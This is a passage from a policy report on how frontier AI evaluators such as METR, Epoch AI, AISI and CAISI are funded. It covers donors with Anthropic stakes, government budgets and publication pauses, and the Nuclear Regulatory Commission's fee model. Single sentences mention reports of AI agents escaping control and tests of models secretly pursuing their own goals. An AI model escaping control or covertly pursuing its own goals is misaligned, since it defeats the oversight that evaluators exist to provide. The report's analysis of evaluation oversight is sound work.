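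METR could also buy its own tokens for released models. Spending $3.7 million a year would have strained its budget in 2025, but that is only about 5% of the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026. Donors might object to their money going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR would have less to spend on staff. However, METR would become an ordinary customer for that part of its work, and a developer would find it harder to justify cutting off a paying customer than ending free access.

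Smaller evaluators can't afford this, so governments could buy tokens in bulk and distribute them through a body that has no say in the findings. Developers would still set the price, and a government might want a discount for such a large order. Public computing centres could help more directly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer. But the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run only on computers that those companies control or approve.

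None of these purchases would give METR access to an unreleased model. That would take a law giving qualified evaluators a right of access that a developer couldn't withdraw after a bad report. In the simple model, *d* would then fall close to zero for the most valuable part of *V*. The EU's AI Act partly does this by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint outside experts to test it. The experts then depend on the Commission to invite them. A broader right would need rules about who qualifies, how they protect secrets and who pays for the computing, since a developer could otherwise charge evaluators more than they can afford.

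Without a law, a developer could commit by contract to give an evaluator several years of tokens and early access, and let an outside panel decide whether the evaluator had broken the terms. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

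## Philanthropic money and the few donors behind it

Donors pay METR's staff and fund much of the other testing done outside the developers. A few donors provide most of the money, and several of these were early investors in Anthropic.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model and its tests. It matches each evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside groups appear in the cards of several developers, and some of these groups get money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

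The outside funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. In such a small field, some funders would appear repeatedly even if evaluators got their donors at random, but the funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The comparison with chance doesn't explain why. Perhaps few other donors care about the subject, or perhaps big donors prefer the evaluators that developers also like to use.

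The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, which is often a name without an amount. METR, for example, lists its supporters but not what each one gave. Without the amounts, it is harder to tell how much an evaluator depends on each funder.

### The main donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mostly recommends grants for other donors to pay, usually Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former journalist Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning* (2025) records one such grant, of $12,545 for a workshop on AI governance. The couple have given away more than $4 billion across all causes, including over $600 million in 2025, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025).

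Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding vary widely. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous and critical essay, puts it at 30% to 40% of all tracked funding, or about $336 million since 2017. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the same sum but a share of about 60%. The essay's numbers are unreliable (elsewhere it gives $336 million as the total for all causes), so both shares are rough guides at best.

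The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It has given $141 million to $150 million since 2019, according to the same two sources. A formula combines several recommenders' judgements of the applicants, so decisions about grants are less concentrated than the funding. Longview Philanthropy runs pooled funds for many donors and has directed about $198 million towards reducing AI risks, according to the essay. METR receives support from the Audacious Project and from Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

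Epoch AI publishes one of the most detailed funding records of any evaluator. The record, *Funders*, lists every donation of $70,000 or more and gives the amount for nearly all of them. The table combines those amounts with grants to other groups that test models or examine developers' safety practices.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million in nine grants | June 2022 to October 2026 |
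| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 in two grants | May and October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | January 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | December 2025 |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million | Reported September 2026 |
| Alignment Research Center, where METR began | Open Philanthropy | About $1.5 million | 2022 |

The Redwood Research figure comes from *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), and the Alignment Research Center figure comes from the anonymous essay.

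Epoch AI's other listed donors together gave about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the total. This leaves out small gifts, the Schmidt Sciences grant and income from contracts, which include model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Even so, it is hard to think of a developer that supplies close to that share of an evaluator's income. If other professions' limit of 10% or 15% from one client applied to donors, Epoch AI would far exceed it.

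### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

According to an EA Forum entry on Anthropic, Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to AI safety, led the next round of $580 million, which Tallinn also joined. Tallinn has said his policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

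Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own their stake personally. Their spokesman told the New York Times that they transferred it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper said the stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

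Bass (2026), a critic writing on social media, says that Good Ventures Foundation holds Anthropic shares that rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of its portfolio. The foundation does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, but a stake of that size is plausible. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of public trading in November, and $7.7 billion is about 0.5% of that.

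Bass argues that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic because the wealth of METR's donors depends on the company. The argument holds only if this money reaches METR and the dependence is strong enough to matter.

METR's list of supporters doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. The $1.5 million went to the Alignment Research Center before METR split off, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is critical of the field, says METR deliberately moved away from this source. But METR's list is incomplete (it ends with "many others"), and it includes Longview's pooled funds, whose donors METR doesn't name. The link to Tallinn is better documented, because METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. So METR probably receives some money from an early Anthropic investor, but the public record doesn't support the claim that it depends on Moskovitz's shares.

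Suppose a donor keeps half its wealth in Anthropic and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. A harsh report lowers Anthropic's share price by 2%, so the donor is 1% poorer and cuts all its grants by 1%. The evaluator loses $100,000 a year, which is too little to give it much reason to soften its reports. But on a $7.7 billion holding, the donor loses $154 million, almost 19 times what METR spent in 2025. The danger is therefore that the donor resents that loss and withdraws the whole $10 million.

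Moskovitz doesn't look like such a donor. He told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which would presumably cost the nonprofit a lot of money if they did. His statement is only moderate evidence of how a damaging report would affect grants, and a future board might think differently.

Tallinn's current stake in Anthropic is less clear. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board and the main funder of SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The cuts make it less likely that SaferAI is protecting its donor's investment. They don't show whether Anthropic deserves first place, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy that would help a reader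 judge.

### Gifts from developers' employees

Gifts from an AI company's employees can tie a testing organization to that company more closely than a donor's investments do. METR refuses such gifts, but Transluce accepts them and publishes the totals. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and owns no shares in them.

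The 32% is about twice the higher of the usual limits on income from one client. Transluce gives only the combined share, so the money could have come from one person or from 30. The difference would matter a great deal, since 30 people are unlikely to withdraw their funding together over a single report.

The gifts could also bias Transluce against a developer. Transluce is now working inside OpenAI, and people who own Anthropic shares might gain from a report that makes OpenAI look careless. In such cases, Transluce's policy requires it to disclose with its findings any funding from the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

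This kind of money is about to become much more plentiful. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the company's pledge covers 5% of all its shares, it is worth about $80 billion at November's price. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, although Stan notes that Berger's projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

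Evaluators would need only a tiny fraction of this. METR would have to refuse a cheque from a co-founder, but it is less obvious whether it should refuse one from a foundation that a co-founder endowed but an independent board controls.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism and the likely replies

Bak-Coleman objects to the whole arrangement more than to any single gift. In his November 2026 post, he describes billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities setting up evaluators, and staff moving freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, with a charity between them and the groups checking for pollution. His standard is METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

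He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees of developers have sold theirs. He answers that individual motives are irrelevant, because the public has to find the evaluators' independence believable.

The reply about charitable vehicles deserves more credit than he gives it, because a donor who can't keep the gain has less reason to protect the share price. But the charity's staff and grantees still benefit when the shares rise, so the reply is incomplete. The oil comparison also treats two different situations as one. Shell paying for its own inspector would be like Anthropic paying Accenture. A foundation that owns Shell shares and pays for inspectors has a weaker financial tie, which varies with the size of its holding. Now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares, many ordinary endowments and pension funds will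 own a few, and excluding all of them would leave almost no donors.

Bak-Coleman's test works better when applied to one evaluator at a time. A reasonable outsider would probably trust a report on Anthropic somewhat less after learning that Anthropic employees had supplied a third of the evaluator's revenue, but might not be concerned about a small grant from a fund with hundreds of donors. Bak-Coleman's diagram of connections, which he says is not exhaustive, can't distinguish these cases because it shows which links exist but not how large they are.

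### Which risks donors pay to test

A donor can shape a field by choosing which proposals to fund, even without influencing any findings. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on testing AI capabilities listed relevance to global catastrophic risk first among its necessary criteria for new benchmarks. A researcher who wanted to measure bias in hiring software would have had to seek funding elsewhere.

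Some evidence suggests that other risks get less attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources. Developers' reporting on issues like bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it was declining. Because this finding is mainly about developers, it can't show that donors focused on catastrophic risks crowded out other work. Those donors may instead have funded testing that nobody else would have paid for. A company that buys hiring software has a reason to pay for a bias test, but no single customer has much reason to pay for a test of whether a model helps terrorists.

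Some philanthropic money pays for testing risks other than catastrophes. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, granted $200,000 to Apart Research to test for manipulation on behalf of the European AI Office, and it also supports FAR.AI's work on the same risk. Donors are adding to the modest sum that the Commission's tender set aside for manipulation.

Some critics think donor-funded evaluators are too timid. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until somebody proves that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. Bass makes nearly the opposite charge, that the same donors spread alarm about AI and then fund the remedy. Both criticisms concern the questions evaluators ask. Transluce's policy forbids funders to control its outputs or rule out areas of inquiry. That protects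 a study once it is under way, but no such policy can make a donor fund a study it doesn't want.

### Short grants and sudden losses

The need to win the next grant also affects how evaluators work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* recounts the experience of the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, who published a post-mortem in May 2026. He described six-month grant cycles with no contact from the funder in between, and he lived partly on his savings. Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million, and developers then released features similar to his tools. As a rejected applicant, he isn't a neutral witness, and the funder may have been right about the project. Even so, a six-month grant would run out long before a laboratory trial like the one in Boston finished.

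Short grants also encourage striking results. If a $5 million grant has an 80% chance of renewal after an alarming report and a 60% chance after a dull one, the alarming report is worth an extra $1 million on average. Testers on shorter grants face that temptation more often. The Boston trial is a mildly encouraging counterexample, because the team published an undramatic result even though Sentinel Bio, which worries about biological weapons, helped pay for the trial.

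A large donor's departure can hurt many organisations at once. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants, by the essay's estimate. The essay also cites Redwood Research, whose reported income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. American non-profits often record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised, so reported income can fall this sharply even when a donor's support is steady. Redwood drew on its reserves to spend $2.9 million in 2024, and its later grant of $36 million would cover 12 years at that rate. A single decision by Coefficient Giving therefore matters a great deal to Redwood, but the drop in income doesn't show that the funder is unreliable.

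### Spreading the risk

More donors would help, and Coefficient Giving has itself called for them. An evaluator with a single donor who has a 10% chance of leaving each year has a 10% chance of losing everything that year. With ten equal donors who each have the same 10% chance of leaving and decide independently, the chance of losing more than half its income in a year is about one in 7,000. FAR.AI has raised over $30 million from several funders, which shows that a broader base is possible. But donors who all hold their wealth in AI shares are not independent, because a crash would hit them together. Foundations could reduce that risk by selling some of their Anthropic shares and buying other assets, which would also reduce their financial interest in the company's success.

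A cap on any one donor's share could force an organization to refuse most of its funding. If Epoch AI had limited Coefficient Giving to 15% of its listed donations, and the other donors had given the same $2.2 million, it could have accepted only about $390,000 of the $47.8 million that Coefficient Giving gave. A cap would have to be phased in, perhaps with the main donor offering to match new money from others. Until then, most evaluators would benefit more from a grant that lasts three to five years, with payments that the donor can't cancel because of what the evaluator finds.

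An endowment, a sum that an organisation invests to live on the returns, would free an evaluator from seeking grant renewals. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, METR would need an endowment of $205 million to cover its 2025 spending of $8.2 million. A fund designed to run out after ten years would need at most $82 million at that level of spending, not far above the $71 million that donors promised METR in 2026. However, donors could no longer stop funding the evaluator if its work was bad.

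An endowed evaluator would also have to decide what to invest in. Epoch AI puts part of its funds into semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so that it has more money if AI advances quickly, when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives the evaluator a small version of its donors' conflict of interest. An evaluator that tests frontier models would do better not to own shares in their developers.

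## Government budgets: the British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States fund their own testing institutes out of taxes, so the testers' salaries don't depend on developers or on donors who own Anthropic shares. The British institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

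### What each institute has to spend

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years, "to maintain current operations". This is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million in 2029/30 will buy 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025/26, but DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than inflation. AISI's 100-plus technical staff have tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26.

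CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Congress approved up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the centre's current funding as $11.0 million and the White House's request for fiscal 2027 as $28.0 million. The $1 million above what Congress approved for 2026 may come from elsewhere in NIST.

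The table sets these sums beside what Anthropic expects to invest in embedded evaluation through its partnership with Accenture.

| Organisation | Period | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) | Allocated |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million (about $80 million) | Planned |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Voted |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the White House |
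| Anthropic | Five years from 2026 | At least $200 million on average | Expected by the company |

The American budget is small even for this field. At $300,000 per person-year, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 33 people and nothing else, though government salaries are usually lower. Testing 12 models a year on a demanding set of agent tasks would cost about $7.6 million at list price, including staff, which is three-quarters of CAISI's budget and less than a tenth of AISI's. A laboratory trial like the one in Boston would take another fifth of CAISI's budget.

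### Who asks and who votes

In Britain, DSIT negotiates a multi-year settlement with the Treasury and then divides it among its programmes. The June 2025 settlement included £240 million for AISI over four years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Parliament still votes on the department's spending every year, but ministers have usually decided the amounts by then. Britain has no equivalent of an American government shutdown, because Parliament votes departments an advance before each financial year begins.

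Long settlements make it easier to hire people and plan long studies. In its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), CaSE, which campaigns for research funding, welcomes the security of the first multi-year budget since 2022. But DSIT calls its figures a guide, and can move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and cut work that isn't producing the expected results. In 2025/26, DSIT's revised capital budget was £172.9 million below the figure in the Spending Review, a gap nearly three times AISI's yearly budget. A department can therefore change its plans after a settlement, though the gap doesn't show that AISI lost any money.

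Congress and the president decide CAISI's funding every year. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which passes its own version to the White House budget office, and the president sends a combined budget to Congress. Committees in the House and Senate each write a spending bill, the two chambers agree on a single version, and the president signs it. In June 2026, Gates and Szakal were already describing work on the budget for fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. By then, developers will probably have replaced the models that CAISI tests today.

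Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at existing levels. It passed one on 1 September 2026 that lasts until 11 December, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). CAISI therefore began fiscal 2027 funded at the previous year's rate, although the White House wanted to more than double its funding.

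Another stopgap is likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator on the Appropriations Committee who expects one lasting until February or March. Congress can write exceptions for particular programmes into a stopgap, and the White House has asked for some. Those Trapnell names are for defence, including a missile shield, and for fighting wildfires. Unless CAISI gets an exception, it will go without about $1.4 million of the requested increase each month the stopgap lasts. A full-year bill passed at the end of March could still provide the whole $28 million, but would leave CAISI only six months to hire people and spend it.

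If Congress passes nothing by 11 December, funding lapses. An agency without an appropriation must send home most of its staff, except those whose work protects life or property. Because developers release models so soon after finishing them, a three-week shutdown could take up all the time CAISI has to test one before release. Trapnell says this would be the third lapse of 2026. The first two probably didn't affect CAISI, because Congress had agreed on full-year funding for NIST in January.

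### More support than money

CAISI's budget also depends on NIST's. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress instead approved $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, but more than a third of that was for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Excluding those projects, NIST got $1.184 billion, 2% more than the year before, though funding for its laboratories fell slightly.

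For fiscal 2027 the White House again proposed cutting NIST while spending more on AI, as Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) also describes. NIST's overall funding would fall by 28%, not counting the local projects, while CAISI's would rise by 155%. A House bill would cut NIST by 13% and its laboratories by 14%. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. Cuts to the laboratories could still hurt a better-funded CAISI, because it works with other parts of NIST on standards and measurement.

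Many people in Washington want CAISI to have more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says a procedural rule kept other lawmakers from raising the amount.

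Authorising $20 million or $100 million for CAISI would permit that spending, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. The bill would therefore give CAISI's supporters a funding target to cite without committing Congress to meet it.

The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Yet in November, after months of reports about AI agents escaping control, CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year. Its supporters may want different things from it. OpenAI might prefer one federal tester to many state regulators, and some proposals would also have CAISI license private auditors.

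### What the institutes test

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institute's name in 2025. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February and said it would concentrate on serious risks to security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change affected what the institute studied more than its budget, since the four-year funding settlement came later that year.

The Commerce Department renamed the American institute on 3 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He promised that under the new centre "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. The practical change was smaller than he suggested. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that kept largely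 the same duties, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would go on testing models and writing guidance.

Some of its priorities did change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden security flaws in rivals' models, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

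Many tests for dangerous capabilities clearly fall within "demonstrable risks". Tests of whether a model might secretly pursue its own goals fit less well, because the harm is harder to demonstrate in advance. An official who dislikes such research could use the phrase to argue for stopping it, but the phrase gives developers no say in the decision.

According to Gates and Szakal, the extra $17 million in the 2027 request would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models. It would also fund efforts to promote "global adoption of American AI". More money could therefore expand testing and also make the centre more of an advocate for the companies it tests.

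### What the public learns

The most serious interference reported so far concerns publication. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI security that gave roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Later that month, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. The claim comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the reports with the White House in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

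NIST's list of the centre's publications includes several from after June, so ABC News went too far when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". They include assessments of the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models, a joint exercise with AISI, and guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The pause may have mainly affected reports on American developers' models, which would spare those companies embarrassment while their Chinese rivals still faced scrutiny.

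The list of models could also simply reflect what CAISI is able to test and publish. Z.ai's models are open-weight, so CAISI can run them without asking the company. American developers usually share unreleased models under agreements that protect their secrets, which may limit what CAISI can publish. If the reports are right, the order to stop publishing is stronger evidence of political motives than the list is.

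The government has also kept its wider plans for testing secret. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government. In November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

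None of these reports describes an official changing a test result. Secrecy still affects testers' incentives, because outsiders can't check findings they never see, which lowers the chance of discovery (*q*).

### Directors who did not last

CAISI had two directors in the first seven months of 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the job in April after four days. Khanna says many people blame the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily while still running the rest of the agency (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

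If Burns lost the job because of his connection with Anthropic, the government applied a conflict-of-interest rule far stricter than any evaluator's. A cooling-off period for former employees would be reasonable, but a centre that can't hire people who have worked for developers would have trouble finding anyone who knows how to test frontier models. This administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic.

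In November, ABC News cited two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since an office with a direct interest in the results may be more willing to pay for them.

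The centre has also lost influence to other parts of government. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. CAISI, which is part of the same department, wasn't prominent in the dispute. It also wasn't among the agencies named in July for Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate work on cybersecurity flaws. The incidents of 2026 made AI security more important to the government, but its specialist testers didn't get more money or responsibility.

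### What taxpayers' money does and doesn't solve

A developer can't cut AISI's or CAISI's budget after a harsh report, so what the institutes stand to lose (*V*) doesn't include a developer's fee. Ministers and the White House can still take away money or jobs, and a promised increase can put as much pressure on an evaluator as a threatened cut. Suppose an embarrassing report on an American model made the White House 10 percentage points more likely (an invented figure) to drop its request for an extra $17 million. Publishing the report would then cost CAISI $1.7 million on average, about a sixth of its present budget.

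Whether a government wants to punish such a report depends on its other interests. America's are easy to see because the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also promotes American exports. Britain has a milder form of the same problem. AISI's £240 million is part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is meant to spread the use of AI and also includes up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI. Ministers who have announced a partnership with a developer, or bought its products, have reason to hope that its models pass the government's tests.

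A government can also have good reasons for wanting to hear about a model's problems. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, voters may blame ministers, whereas a donor or a consultancy would face less public anger. Officials lose little by learning about problems in a report they can read privately. The greater danger is that they will keep those problems from the public, which CAISI's pause in publication makes easier.

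Public money doesn't buy access to unreleased models either. AISI has access agreements with the major developers, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary. A developer could let its agreement lapse, or share a model too late for a thorough test, without breaking the law. Governments have more leverage over developers than METR does, but CAISI may currently have less than AISI. CAISI has no permanent director and must report to a White House that favours what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", so a developer has little to fear from offending it.

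After the June ban on Anthropic's models, developers may cooperate more with CAISI to avoid similar treatment, or they may give its testers less access because they work for the department that imposed the ban. A tester in a separate agency would find it easier to persuade developers that what they share won't be used against them.

### Would a longer budget or a law help?

Reformers often propose protecting public evaluators by giving them multi-year budgets or establishing them in law. The British and American records suggest that each protects some things better than others. Comparing AISI directly with CAISI is a weak test of these protections, because the two countries differ in their politics and in how much their economies depend on AI. Other bodies funded by the same budgets offer more evidence.

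| Body | Protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Four-year budget | Funding plan unchanged so far, but 9% below 2025/26 |
| UK Space Agency | Four-year budget | Ministers decided to merge it into DSIT in April 2026 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Four-year budget and its own law | Funding to rise from £184 million to £400 million |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership, part of NIST | Basis in law | White House requested nothing for 2027; a House bill kept its $175 million |
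| CAISI | Neither | Funding stayed at about $10 million; two directors left; officials reportedly paused publication |

The Space Agency's planned funding rises slightly to 2029/30 despite the merger. A multi-year budget can therefore continue to fund an activity after the organisation that ran it is gone. AISI is already a directorate of DSIT, so it has even less formal separation to lose. Its settlement runs to March 2030, past the latest date for Britain's next general election, and a new government could reopen it.

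A law makes it harder to abolish a body, but doesn't guarantee its income. Parliament barred ministers from dissolving ARIA, which funds high-risk research, for ten years after the 2022 act that created it. That protection doesn't oblige ministers to increase ARIA's budget, which is more than doubling mainly because they like what it does. Congress established the Manufacturing Extension Partnership in law, yet the White House requested no money for it. The programme's best protection seems to be its support in Congress. CAISI's supporters in Congress might likewise prevent its abolition even without a law, since the House committee's vote was unanimous.

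Neither kind of protection would have kept CAISI's reports public. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to close, but a president could still choose a compliant director, and a ten-year budget would leave the same officials in charge of what it published. A law requiring publication within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with redactions only for genuine secrets, would address the problem more directly. Officials could still stretch the exceptions, but they would have to defend each redaction instead of withholding whole reports. Congress could also let CAISI report to it directly, so lawmakers of both parties would see the findings even when the White House wanted to withhold them.

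## Regulators funded by fees: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress could fund AI testing through fees on developers instead of taxes, as it already does for most nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects America's commercial reactors, and the law requires it to recover most of its costs from the companies it regulates. Unlike an AI developer that hires an evaluator, a reactor's owner can't choose its inspector.

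### From Congress's vote to a reactor's bill

The Commission requests a budget each year, and Congress decides how much it can spend. The Commission then bills the companies it regulates. *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation* (Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra, 2021) explains that these fees go to the Treasury to offset what Congress has provided. Collecting more in fees therefore doesn't give the Commission more to spend.

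The amounts for fiscal 2026 appear in the Commission's yearly fee rule, NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Budget set by Congress | $971.5 million |
| Work that taxpayers cover, such as homeland security and rules for advanced reactors | $152.6 million |
| Amount to recover from companies, after small billing adjustments | $818.8 million |
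| Expected from hourly fees | $188.2 million |
| Left for annual fees | $630.6 million |

The Commission charges hourly fees for work it does for a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The standard rate is $337 an hour, and less than half of that pays for the staff who do the work. The rest covers overheads such as managers, computers and rent.

Annual fees cover what remains, including research and writing general rules. The NRC divides $527.6 million equally among the 95 operating reactors, which comes to $5,554,000 each. It also charges $325,000 per reactor towards regulating spent fuel and closed reactors.

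Suppose the Commission's staff spend 3,000 hours on one reactor in a year (an invented figure). The owner's bill would be:

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual fee for an operating reactor | $5,554,000 |
| Annual fee for spent fuel and closed reactors | $325,000 |
| 3,000 hours at $337 | $1,011,000 |
| Total | $6,890,000 |

The Commission expects to bill this group of companies $158.6 million in hourly fees, or about $1.7 million per reactor. But the total includes fees from companies that want to build new reactors, so the fees for a typical operating reactor are lower.

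Annual fees rise when hourly fees fall, and vice versa. Expected hourly billing for power reactors dropped by $15.5 million in 2026, which is one reason the annual fee went up by 4%. If one plant has a problem that takes 1,000 extra hours to inspect, its owner pays $337,000 more, and the combined annual fees for all 95 reactors eventually fall by the same amount. The Commission therefore ends up with the same total revenue whether or not it finds the problem.

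### Changes in the law since 1990

A 1952 law let federal agencies charge identifiable recipients for services. In November 1990 Congress told the Commission to recover its entire budget for fiscal years 1991 to 1995 through fees, as an NRC official later explained to the commissioners. NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; 100% Fee Recovery* (1991) introduced the new charges. Congress extended the requirement, and in 1998 the Commission had to collect $454.8 million, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (1998).

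Congress later lowered the share in steps to about 90%. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 raised it again to about 100%, excluding certain kinds of work. NRC's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) put the new formula into effect. The act also limits a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level adjusted for inflation. That limit is now $6.537 million, almost $1 million above the current fee.

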